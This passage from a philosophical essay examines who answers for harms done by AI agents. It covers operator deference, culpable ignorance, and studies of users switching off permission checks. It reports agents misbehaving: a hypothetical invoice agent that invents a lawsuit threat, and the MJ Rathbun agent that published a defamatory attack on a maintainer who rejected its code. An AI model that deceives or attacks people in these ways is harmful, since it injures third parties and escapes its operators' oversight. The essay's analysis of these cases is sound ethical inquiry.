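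| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The owner can't tell the bakery why the email mentioned a lawsuit |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A tax office uses a private company's agent to chase debts and can't say how it picks them |
| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to carry it out | It never occurs to the owner that she ought to keep an eye on the agent |

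Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "moral accountability" to mean something close to what Shoemaker calls answerability. They think people should want this kind of accountability, though nobody wants to be culpable, because being able to explain yourself is part of living with others.

They call Matthias and Sparrow fatalists, who treat a gap in culpability as the whole problem and as unsolvable. Deflationists, who dismiss the problem, underestimate what is new about AI. Solutionists expect a single remedy to be enough, such as software that explains its outputs or a stricter liability law. An explanation of how the agent works might help the owner answer the bakery, but it wouldn't make her notice beforehand that she had anything to supervise. A liability law might get the lawyer's fee repaid without anyone explaining why the email was sent.

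The distinction also limits what the original argument can prove. Blame requires control and knowledge, so if nobody had either, nobody is to blame. If answerability has the same requirements, nobody has to answer for the threat either, but philosophers disagree about whether it does.

### Must the act reflect a judgment?

Shoemaker ties answerability to the quality of a person's judgment. As Kiener explains the view, a harmful outcome reflects someone's judgment if she still endorses her reasons afterwards, or if it makes sense for her to look back at how she decided and change something. The kitchen firm's owner would presumably write more than one line next time, or read the drafts. So Shoemaker could call her answerable, at least for the way she set the agent to work. But on this view, an operator who had already taken every sensible precaution would not be answerable, because she would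 have nothing to change.

Smith also connects answerability to judgment. She holds that we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgments about reasons, including judgments we have never put into words. That covers most of our attitudes, and much of what we forget or fail to notice. On her view, to blame someone is, at least implicitly, to demand that she justify herself. Smith thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, so she has to show that Shoemaker's other two kinds are not separate from it.

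#### Smith against a separate attributability

Shoemaker argues that some things are attributable to a person who can't answer for them. One of his cases, taken from Smith's own work, is a man who fears spiders but sincerely believes they are harmless. The irrationality seems to be his, but he has no reasons for it. Smith replies that the man is answerable for the fear and for the belief, and that his irrationality is just having both. She compares him to someone who despises people of other races and refuses to hire them. Once we hold that person responsible for those attitudes, it makes little sense to ask whether he is also responsible for his racism.

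In another of Shoemaker's cases, a serial killer's mother judges her son to be worthless but still cares about him. Shoemaker thinks her love reveals something about her even though it doesn't rest on reasons. Smith suspects it does rest on reasons, which come from the life she and her son have shared. A mother who had given him up for adoption at birth and never seen him again would probably not feel the same. Smith admits that she can't prove this and that such examples won't settle the matter.

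Smith's better argument is that Shoemaker's definition is too broad. He counts a trait as attributable if it helps to explain a person's motives and attitudes in moral matters. Obsessive-compulsive disorder can do that, but few of us hold people responsible for having it. If a woman can't leave the house because she is terrified of contamination, we don't call her a coward. If you call Joe a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital, and then learn that Joe has a severe form of the disorder, you take it back. Smith concludes that words like "coward" assume that a person can answer for what she does.

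This seems right about "coward" and "disloyal", but less clearly right about "cruel". Many people would still call Shoemaker's psychopath cruel after a psychiatrist had explained his condition.

#### Smith against a separate accountability

Shoemaker separated answerability from accountability by contrasting Martha's disappointment at George's carnations with her fury at his affairs. Smith thinks George bears the same kind of responsibility for both, though the affairs are a much worse failing. In her version of the carnation story, Martha loses patience and tells George, with obvious resentment, that she doesn't like carnations. Martha now seems to be holding him to account, but George is the same man and has done the same thing, so Smith asks how Martha's reaction could change the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith thinks disappointment, resentment and open reproach belong on a single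 scale, and that all of them presuppose answerability.

Smith's argument is a reason not to define kinds of responsibility by how angry other people get, but it doesn't imply that everyone who must answer deserves blame. Smith says that an answerable person is open to criticism if she turns out to have broken a moral norm, and she may not have broken one. So the bakery could still ask the owner for her reasons before deciding what to think of her.

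#### Which question can the bakery ask?

Neither philosopher gives the bakery quite what it wants. The threat did not reflect the owner's judgment, because she made no judgment about it. Her failure to read the emails might reflect her judgment, if it shows she cared little about how her customers were treated. On Smith's view, she would then be answerable for that failure. But if answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, nobody seems to be morally responsible for the threat itself, so the gap remains.

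In *Answerability without Answers*, Hubbs (2013) defends Smith against Shoemaker's claim that it is pointless to demand reasons from someone who has none. He borrows the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe's observation that "Why did you do that?" can be a good question even when the honest answer is "No reason". So the owner can't avoid the question of why she left the agent unsupervised by saying that she never thought about it.

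Anscombe also described a man who is pumping water into a house, unaware that somebody has poisoned the water. He can explain why he is moving the lever up and down, but if you ask why he is poisoning the household, he can reject the question because he didn't know he was doing so. The owner can reject "Why did you tell us you were suing?" in the same way.

### The lorry driver

Kiener thinks the bakery can properly ask about the threat itself. He drops the requirement that a harm reflect a person's judgment, and argues from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child. In Kiener's version, the driver was not negligent, and neither intended nor could have foreseen what happened. Williams wanted to understand the driver's regret, but Kiener asks what the driver owes the child's family. Shoemaker says this driver isn't answerable, since he had no reason for hitting the child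 and has nothing to change about the way he drives.

Kiener says that he is, because he meets two conditions that are jointly enough:

- He caused the harm.
- He had an obligation beforehand to guard against harm of that type, as every driver does.

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. Like strict liability in law, it doesn't require fault. But Kiener's driver can clear himself of blame by proving that he was careful, which would not help a defendant under strict liability. He may need to say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. The family are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he was careful.

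#### Why he owes the family an answer

The argument starts from an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner. Suppose you have a reason to take your children to the beach today, but you don't. Even if you had a good excuse, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least saying sorry.

Kiener has to adapt this, because the driver took every precaution he should have taken. The precautions were meant to keep him from hitting anyone, and he has still hit a child. Kiener argues that the next best thing now is for him to answer the family, and so accept that the accident has connected him to them and given them a claim on him. Calling the death bad luck and saying that it has nothing to do with him would be callous, and it would wrong the family a second time by treating their loss as no concern of his. Kiener doesn't think this argument is conclusive,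 but he offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver.

A rival explanation is that the accident gave the driver new duties, such as a duty to treat the family with compassion, without making him responsible for the death. Kiener says that it doesn't matter for his purposes whether the duties are old or new, but it may matter in milder cases. A duty of compassion explains why the driver must speak to the dead child's parents, because silence would be cruel. It doesn't explain as well why the firm must answer to a bakery that has lost a few hundred pounds, because silence there would only be rude. If the firm owes the bakery an answer however little anyone has suffered, an obligation the firm already had is the better explanation.

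#### The two conditions and the invoices

The firm probably meets both of Kiener's conditions. Its instruction helped cause the threat, and it had a duty not to deceive its customers. The bakery's unpaid bill also helped cause the threat, but the bakery had no duty to guard against lies about lawsuits, so it isn't answerable.

The obligation condition is harder to apply to stranger acts. Suppose again that the agent had sent health inspectors a false report of rats in the café's kitchen. A firm that chases invoices has no particular duty concerning rats, but it does have a duty not to harm people with lies. If the report is described as a harmful lie, the firm should have guarded against it. Kiener insists that the obligations concern specific types of harm, because otherwise his theory would make people answerable for any harm they cause. But an operator's answerability for an AI agent's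 odder acts depends on how specific those types are, and he gives no rule for deciding that.

His account also covers only harms, so it leaves open whether the owner must answer for the 5% discount, which pleased the café and cost only the firm money.

### Too many people to ask

If Kiener is right, AI does not leave us with nobody to hold responsible. It leaves us with far too many people.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the sensors mistake a gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres lose their grip, causing a crash. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused it alone. Kiener says that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, as must the testers, the regulators,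 the designers of the warning lights, and anyone else who contributed to it and had a relevant duty. He excludes people whose work would have caused the crash if something else had not caused it first.

Kiener relies here on Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility is not a pie, from which each person gets a smaller slice the more people there are. Carol can't excuse herself by saying that Dan was involved too. Her causal contribution may affect how strong her duty to answer is, or whether the victims should go to her first, but it doesn't affect whether she is answerable, which Kiener treats as all-or-nothing.

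In practice we can't demand answers from everyone who contributed to a harm, and Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. He suggests that someone can resolve this dilemma by taking responsibility. If Carol declares that she will answer for the crash, nobody wrongs her by asking her to. Kiener (2025) develops the ideas of strict answerability and taking responsibility in a book.

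The charge of arbitrariness seems exaggerated when the harm comes from an agent with an identifiable operator. The bakery has good reasons to start with the kitchen firm. It knows the firm, the email came from the firm's address, and the firm stood to gain from the payment. The bakery would have more trouble finding the right engineer at the developer, who might have worked on the model two years earlier with several hundred other people.

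### Is strict answerability too thin?

Some philosophers will say that this isn't moral responsibility at all. The driver did nothing wrong and would do nothing differently, so calling him responsible may add nothing beyond saying that he caused a death and ought to talk to the family. Kiener's own definition strengthens this objection. He says that to answer for something is to give one's justifying reasons and explain the good one saw in acting as one did. The driver can explain why he was driving and how careful he was, but he has no reasons for hitting the child. Kiener also counts an acknowledgement or an apology as an answer, but that is a much looser sense of "answering" than Smith's.

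Others may accept that strict answerability is a kind of responsibility but object that blame is still missing. Kiener responds that missing blame leaves a gap only if blame is needed. If people who cause harm reliably come forward, explain themselves and show what care they took, he doesn't see why we would still need blame. He allows blame where their answers reveal a fault, and he asks those who still see a gap to say what else is missing.

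Sparrow could object that strict answerability gives the relatives of the dead soldiers only part of what he thought they deserved. Somebody has to tell them what happened, and because there is no punishment, the arrangement is much less unfair to the commanding officer. But it can't give them the reasons for the bombing, because those were the aircraft's and not the officer's. Sparrow also wanted there to be someone to prosecute, because he thought armies would behave far worse if nobody ever faced trial.

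Kiener's challenge is harder to meet for most of an invoice agent's mistakes. The bakery wanted an explanation, an apology and its lawyer's fee, and strict answerability provides the first two. A court or an insurer could make sure the fee is paid without anyone deciding that the owner is a bad person. It's not obvious that the bakery would then be missing anything, unless the owner had been careless, and in that case the owner can be blamed, so there is no gap in blame.

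### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, defend the gap with mathematics. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares. People and AI agents can both hold shares. Any legitimate division has to satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: only those whose actions had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
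2. Foreseeability bound: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
3. Non-vacuity: at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

"Attributability" here means only causal contribution. It doesn't require an act to express what someone values, as Watson's attributability does, or to be under anyone's control.

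The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model informs a second model that recommends treatment, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and her corrections go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. *A* is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop.

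They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee what it produces with a probability above 1 − *A*, because everyone's predictions have to pass through some agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from them. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share can exceed 1 − *A* either. If the smallest such loop has *n* members, and nobody outside it affects the outcome, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). Completeness requires them to reach 1, which is impossible when

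*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a group of three trading agents has an autonomy of 0.70. Each member can then hold a share of at most 0.30, for a total of 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 can't go to anyone. Better audits or oversight boards don't help unless they make the agents less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that without a feedback loop, a legitimate division exists however autonomous the agents are.

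They also generated 3,000 artificial groups at random, each with five people and five AI agents, and found a shortfall in exactly the cases the theorem predicts. They note that this tests only whether the model is consistent with itself. They did not measure the autonomy of any real system.

#### What the axioms assume

The theorem can't count against Kiener, because its axioms already rule out his view. Kiener's driver could not have foreseen the accident, so the foreseeability bound assigns him almost no responsibility, whereas Kiener holds the driver fully answerable. Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided, which Kiener denies. If Carol and Dan can each be fully answerable for one crash, there are no shares to add up and no missing 10%. The proof uses only attributability, the foreseeability bound and completeness, so anyone who rejects either of the last two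 avoids the contradiction.

Even the causal axiom conflicts with Kiener in some cases. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Kiener holds both of them responsible. But Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a person's causal effect by how much the probability of the outcome changes when that person acts differently. If either assassin had not fired, the man would still have died, so neither gets a share of the responsibility.

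Even if we read the theorem as being about blame, where a foreseeability condition is more natural, this particular condition is too strong. Suppose someone drops a brick from a motorway bridge, knowing that it has a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it kills a driver. The foreseeability bound limits her share of responsibility for the death to a tenth, and there is nobody else to take the rest. Most of us would say that she is entirely to blame. The example involves no AI agent and no feedback loop, so the axioms can clash without either. Tibebu and Shemtaga's method for dividing responsibility below the threshold assumes that the contributors' probabilities add up to at least 1, which they don't here.

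The false threat is similar. The owner was not in a loop with the agent, so the theorem poses no difficulty in her case. But neither she nor the developer would have assigned more than a tiny probability to the agent making up a lawsuit against a bakery. If the foreseeability bound were right, almost all the responsibility would go unassigned.

The theorem also assumes that AI agents can hold shares of responsibility. In the medical example the autonomy figure is only 0.175, well below the threshold, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that a legitimate division exists. But two of the three members of that loop are software. If software can't be responsible, as the prevailing view holds, only the doctor can hold a share, and hers can't exceed 0.825. On that view, the axioms would leave a gap at almost any level of autonomy.

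The axioms look most natural for money, since the bakery should recover its lawyer's fee only once. But the law doesn't always divide even money by what each person could foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each defendant liable for all of a harm that can't be divided. The bakery could then claim the full fee from the kitchen firm and leave the firm to recover part of it from the developer.

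## What is the operator's own when it lets the agent act unchecked?

The kitchen firm's owner practised blanket deference, since she read none of the agent's emails before they went out. Handing over the job without checking the agent's work was plainly her own act. People can disagree about how much else is attributable to her.

Perhaps only the choice to let the agent act unsupervised is the owner's own. On this view we can judge her for that choice, but the forty emails are not further acts of hers. Suppose a second firm gives the same agent the same one-line instruction, and the agent happens to send only polite reminders. The two owners made the same choice with the same information, so they were equally careless, and the first was unlucky. That seems fair but incomplete, because it treats deference as a single decision made on the first morning. By the third week the first owner was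 still deferring to the agent, though she could have opened her sent mail on any day and read what it had done.

At the other extreme is the view that every act that follows is also the owner's, as Porter's principle about delegation implies. A defender might compare her to someone who signs a blank cheque and can hardly complain about the amount. But someone who signs a blank cheque knows what kind of thing will be filled in, whereas the owner left nearly everything open, including acts that nobody would compare to filling in a blank, such as reporting a café to the health inspectors.

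A third view is that the owner is to blame for what the agent did only if her ignorance was itself a fault, and that her blame derives from that fault. A careless owner is then to blame for the threat as well as for her carelessness. This view is a form of tracing, and it probably comes closest to what most people would say about the bakery, but it works only if we can tell when ignorance is a fault.

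### The driver who didn't check his brake lights

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when a person is to blame for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses an example of Philip Robichaud's in which a car's brake lights fail and cause a fatal accident. The driver didn't know the lights had failed, so he didn't knowingly do anything dangerous when he braked. If he is to blame, it must be for something earlier, such as not having looked at the lights for a year. Holly Smith called such an act or omission a "benighting act" because it causes the person's later ignorance. If the driver is to blame for not checking the lights, he can be to blame for the accident too, but otherwise his ignorance excuses him.

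Volitionists, including Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy, hold that the operator is blameworthy for not checking only if he was conscious of doing wrong. If it never struck him as wrong to skip the check, he is to blame only if his ignorance traces back to an earlier moment when he knowingly did wrong. Usually there is no such moment, and volitionists accept the consequence that people are to blame much less often than we think.

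Robichaud sets a weaker condition for blame. Few of us believe we must check our brake lights before every journey, but we may well think it would be good to. He argues that a driver who had that thought and ignored it can be to blame. Levy objects that when a reason is too weak to settle the matter, whether the driver acts on it is partly chance.

Others don't require the driver to have thought about it. Fernando Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists have too narrow an idea of control. He asks whether the person could and should have known the fact and had a fair opportunity to find it out. Attributionists look at motives instead. On their view, as *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes it, we are culpable whenever our ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A driver might replace a dead headlight the same day, because he needs it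 to see, but never check his brake lights, which mainly help the people behind him. His ignorance of a dead brake light would show that he cares more about his own safety than theirs.

On the volitionist view, the kitchen firm's owner is almost certainly blameless, because it never occurred to her that she ought to check. This is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that, if blame required conscious awareness of wrongdoing, people could avoid it by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. A firm that never thought about its agent would then escape the blame borne by a firm that worried about its agent and did nothing.

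Rudy's questions suit the owner better. She could have read forty emails in half an hour, and a firm that writes to its customers ought to know what it is telling them. Levy objects to views of this kind that expecting someone to notice a thing when nothing prompts her is expecting her to avoid wrongdoing by chance. That objection has some force against blaming a cook who forgets to turn off the stove once in his life, but much less when someone had a month to look at her own correspondence.

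An owner who is culpably ignorant may not be to blame for everything that results from her ignorance. If she only needs to have been able to foresee the general type of harm, she can be to blame for the threat as long as she could have foreseen that the agent might tell a customer something false.

Daniel Miller points out that this standard can conflict with the usual excuse of ignorance. Suppose the owner could have foreseen the lie but had a good excuse for not thinking about it: her father had died that week. She is to blame for the threat if it is enough that the threat was foreseeable, but not if blameless ignorance always excuses. Several philosophers hold both principles, and they have to give one up. In the owner's case it seems better to keep the excuse, since the question is whether to blame her, and nobody would blame her for being distracted by her father's death.

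### Not knowing, not asking and arranging not to know

Sometimes a person simply doesn't know about a danger. Alvarez and Littlejohn's *When Ignorance is No Excuse* gives the example of someone who puts sugar in the tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. An operator might be in this position if her agent had behaved well in months of careful tests and the developer then changed the model overnight without telling anyone.

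A person who doesn't ask has a weaker excuse, because she had a duty to find out and could have. Criminal lawyers would call you negligent if you left a child alone and failed to see a danger that a reasonable person would have seen, and reckless if you saw the danger and left the child anyway. The kitchen firm's owner looks negligent. She would have been reckless if she had read that agents invent legal threats and used hers anyway.

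It is worse still to arrange not to know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court named two requirements for it, which appear in the text of the ruling on FindLaw:

- The defendant believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

In that case a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to look for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The traditional reason for the doctrine is that people who behave like this are just as culpable as people who know.

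An owner who turns off her agent's daily reports because they clog up her inbox is not wilfully blind. But if she turns them off after two customers have rung to complain that her agent had threatened them, so that she can say she never saw a threat, it no longer seems right to attribute only the decision to defer to her. She deferred in order to get the results of the threats without having to know about them.

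### How common unchecked use is

The best figures concern Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software on the user's computer. It can ask permission before it acts, and users can tell it not to ask. In a February 2026 Anthropic study, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and people gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

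Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has figures from the following summer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. About 62% of users had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. When the agent did ask, users said yes 97% of the time. In August, Anthropic began to have software approve the agent's actions in the user's place by default on several of its plans.

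The kitchen firm's owner is clearly not unusual, though most of the actions that people approve without checking are surely harmless, and programmers may behave differently from people who use agents to write to customers.

Careful people also stop checking. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Simon Willison (2026), a software engineer for 25 years, writes that he no longer reviews every line his coding agents write, even for software that other people will rely on. He expects Claude Code to get routine tasks right, such as writing code that fetches records from a database. He also feels guilty, and wonders whether it is responsible to use code he hasn't reviewed.

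*Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled* quotes Willison's earlier, stricter rule that he would not add code to a project unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it did. The rule kept him directly answerable for the code, because he could give a reason to anyone who asked why it did something. Now he can always say why he trusts the agent but sometimes can't explain the code.

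In August 2026 Willison added that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change to software. A programmer who runs good tests has checked the agent's work without reading it. The owner of the kitchen firm did nothing comparable. Willison also thinks it is fine not to look at the code of a personal tool whose bugs can harm only its maker, but "grossly irresponsible" not to look when the software is for other people.

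### When the agent is more reliable than the operator

Deference can also be the careful choice. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's approval software stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more requests.

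There were only six cases in which a tester stopped a command that the software would have let through. Requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6% of the dangerous commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% caught by the software alone. The testers were not working on their own projects, and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, Anthropic found a difference in the same direction in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with software approval.

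The software in that study checks an agent's actions, but an agent's own judgment could likewise be better than its operator's. Suppose the kitchen firm's owner had good evidence that her agent made fewer mistakes in letters to customers than she did when writing them late at night after work. Her edits to its drafts would mostly make them worse. So she lets the agent send its letters unread, and one in ten thousand still mentions a lawsuit that the agent invented.

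It would be hard to blame her for that letter, because she didn't know about it, and her ignorance didn't result from any earlier fault. She might still have to pay for the bakery's lawyer. She chose the best method available, but she also benefits from it, and it seems unfair to make her customers bear the losses from its rare failures.

The operator's decision to defer to the agent is still attributable to her, and it reflects rather well on her. But we can't infer anything about what she values from the letter itself. For the same reason, she can't take much credit for the tact of the other 9,999 letters.

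Answerability changes least. The bakery can ask the operator why she let an agent write to it unsupervised, and she now has a good answer, but she still can't say why the agent mentioned a lawsuit. On Smith's view, she is answerable only for her decision to leave the agent unsupervised, while on Kiener's she is also answerable for the threat, however careful she was.

An agent is only reliable at particular tasks, though. It may well be better than the owner at writing a firm but polite letter. But she knows whether her business is suing anybody, and needs no expertise to see that a sentence about court proceedings is false. So she could sensibly defer to the agent about tone, but not about her own business's affairs.

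#### Deferring to a human expert

We often defer to experts, and nobody thinks us careless for it. As with the debt collector, hardly anyone would blame the owner if a reputable solicitor had invented the proceedings, even though she would have had no more control over his letter than over the agent's.

At larger companies, Willison would happily use another team's image-resizing service and read its code only if something went wrong. He has started to treat coding agents the same way, and this makes him uneasy because Claude Code, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose and "can't take accountability for what it's done".

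A reputation gives people a reason to trust the team, and a long record of good work could do the same for an agent. But a reputation also means that somebody minds when the trust turns out to be misplaced, and can explain or apologise. No record of good work can replace that. So an operator who defers to an agent may be as blameless as one who defers to an equally reliable solicitor, and yet have more to answer for. The bakery could demand an explanation from the solicitor, but with an agent it could demand one only from the firm, and perhaps the developer.

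A good record can also mislead. Willison worries that every time a model gets something right without supervision, he becomes more likely to trust it at the wrong moment. The agent's success with thirty-nine reminders is decent evidence about the fortieth, but poor evidence about what the agent will do when a customer argues back.

### MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project required a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this small task aside for beginners to learn on.

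The agent then researched Shambaugh and published an attack of about 1,100 words on its blog. It claimed that he had felt threatened and was trying to "protect his little fiefdom" (quoted in Cyber Magazine, 2026). Willison reported at the time that the agent also posted a link to the attack under the rejected change, with the words "Judge the code, not the coder". About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online supported the agent.

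The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, and Shambaugh published parts of it. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work, and afterward mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it beforehand. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The agent ran for six days after the attack appeared.

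Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He thinks the difference matters little to the victims of such attacks, but it greatly affects what the operator is to blame for, because an operator who ordered the attack can't plead ignorance of it. If the statement is true, the operator showed the agent blanket deference.

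#### Does the attack show what the operator is like?

A file that set the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" and to champion free speech. If the operator wrote those lines, some of the belligerence may be theirs. But the agent could also edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech appeared.

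The way the operator deferred to the agent is better evidence. They ran it on an isolated machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They were more relaxed about everybody else. *Hit Agent* reproduces a line from their statement that says "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) Like the driver who replaces his headlights and never looks at his brake lights, the operator had thought about what an agent might do to its owner, and hardly at all about what it might do to a stranger. That attitude is attributable to the operator no matter who wrote the personality file.

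#### What must the operator answer for?

The operator says they don't know why the agent wrote the attack. If that's true, they can reject the question "Why did you attack Shambaugh?", much as Anscombe's man at the pump can reject the question of why he is poisoning the household, but they can't reject the question of why they told the agent to deal with critics without consulting them. They answer that question in their statement by saying that the whole point of the experiment was to see what the agent would do by itself. Shambaugh notes that they don't explain why the agent was still running six days later.

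On Kiener's view, the operator must answer for the attack too, because they helped cause it and had a duty not to spread false accusations about people. But it is difficult to answer properly while anonymous, since Shambaugh can't check the operator's statement or be sure of a reply if he asks about its gaps.

#### Is blame fair?

The operator can plead ignorance for the period before they heard about the attack. They don't seem to have arranged it. They had the agent keep a blog partly to read what it was doing, and nothing suggests they thought an attack was likely, but they didn't ask. In their defence, Shambaugh says that this type of attack had not happened before, and OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, was only about two weeks old. Anyone who thinks a person must have foreseen exactly this kind of harm to be blamed for it would probably excuse them.

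The excuse is weak under a looser standard. The operator had set up an agent to publish regularly under its own name and argue with strangers without supervision, and could easily have foreseen that it might publish something unfair about one of them. The operator therefore seems to deserve some blame for the attack, though much less than someone who had ordered it.

Once the operator knew about the attack, ignorance was no longer an excuse. They could have taken the post down and stopped the agent. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed up. Leaving it up was the operator's own omission, and we can attribute it to them without a theory of delegation.

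Accountability also includes putting things right. "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," the operator wrote to Shambaugh, who calls the apology half-hearted. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and it has since gone quiet on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. He doesn't know the operator's name, so it would be hard for him to get anything more.

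## What does checking part of the agent's work make the operator's own?

Suppose the kitchen firm's owner had asked to see some of the agent's emails before they went out, and had pressed "approve" on the draft to the bakery, which included the sentence about court proceedings. Her approval could mean that she adopted the email as her own, or only that she chose not to stop it.

Which of these she did depends on what she read and understood. If she read the sentence, knew there were no proceedings and approved it anyway, the threat is hers as fully as if she had typed it. Similarly, a manager who signs a letter that her secretary drafted has written to the customer, and we don't need a theory of delegation to explain why. We can also infer something about the owner's values from the email, because a kind owner who had read the draft would have stopped it.

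Perhaps she was busy and approved the email without reading it. It was waiting for her approval, so she did more to cause the threat than an owner who never sees drafts. She knew she was approving something, so she can't reject the question "Why did you approve it?" But she can still reject "Why did you tell us you were suing?", as Anscombe's man at the pump could reject the question about poison. Or perhaps she read the sentence and wrongly believed that her solicitor had started proceedings. In that case she adopted the statement, but the lie isn't hers because she thought the statement was true.

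The agent also sent emails that it never showed her, and she approved none of them. For those emails, her position is the same as under blanket deference, except that she chose how many emails to see and which ones.

Understanding the email matters more than pressing the button to send it. Suppose the agent sends each draft after an hour unless someone objects. An owner who reads a threatening draft and lets the hour run out has adopted the threat, but an owner who was busy elsewhere and didn't see the draft has not.

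### Reading 60 emails out of 400

A large restaurant supplier might run the same kind of agent to take 400 actions a day, nearly all of them emails. Suppose four of the 400 would harm somebody, and a clerk reads 60, picked at random, before they go out. Assume for now that she recognises every harmful email she reads.

She leaves 340 emails unread, so the chance that any particular harmful email is among them is 340 in 400, or 85%. If it is, 339 of the remaining 399 emails are also unread, which gives the chance for the next harmful one, and so on. The chance that all four slip through is

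340/400 × 339/399 × 338/398 × 337/397 ≈ 0.52.

So the clerk stops nothing on slightly more than half of days. She would have to read 395 emails to have a 95% chance of stopping all four.

She is much better placed to find out what the agent is like. She has only about a 4% chance of reading no harmful email in a five-day week, so by Friday she almost certainly knows that the agent sends them, although about 17 of the week's 20 have gone out. Baum and colleagues draw on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which the supervisor of an automated system plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the work, intervenes, and learns from the result. Reading a random sample helps the clerk learn, but it's a poor way to intervene.

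The clerk is answerable for each of the 60 emails she read, since she can say why she let each one go out. She has no such reasons for the other 340. A customer who received one of those should instead ask why she read only 60, and why she picked them at random when a search for the word "court" would have found most of the legal threats. If her manager set the number and the method, the manager should answer those questions.

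Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's strict answerability to operators. On their view, the supplier would also have to answer for the unread emails themselves, because the supplier could have taken precautions when it decided how many to leave unread.

If the clerk finds one harmful email in the 60 she reads, that rate suggests six or seven in all 400. If she blocks that email and lets the other 340 go out unread, she can no longer say that she had no reason to expect another.

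### When there is more to approve than anyone can read

The supplier could instead require the clerk to approve all 400 emails, which would give her about a minute for each in a seven-hour day. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that once there is far more work than the reviewer can check, nobody is responsible for the individual decisions. They are writing about software companies, where agents write code and a person has to approve each change before it goes live.

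The argument rests on two definitions. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who makes it, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision involves and how it might go wrong well enough to take responsibility for it. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both authority and capacity.

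Let *G* be the number of decisions an hour that need approval, and *H* the number that a person can properly verify in an hour. While *G* is no greater than *H*, the reviewer can understand what she approves. As *G* rises above *H* she has less and less time for each decision. Romanchuk and Bondar hold that beyond some threshold, where

*G* > *τH*,

she has too little time to understand any of them. (The value of *τ* depends on how hard the decisions are and how good the reviewer is.) She still signs, but her signature no longer depends on what she has understood, and they call this ritual review. Companies can run as many agents as they like side by side, so *G* can outgrow any fixed *H*. Better training and tools raise the threshold but don't remove it.

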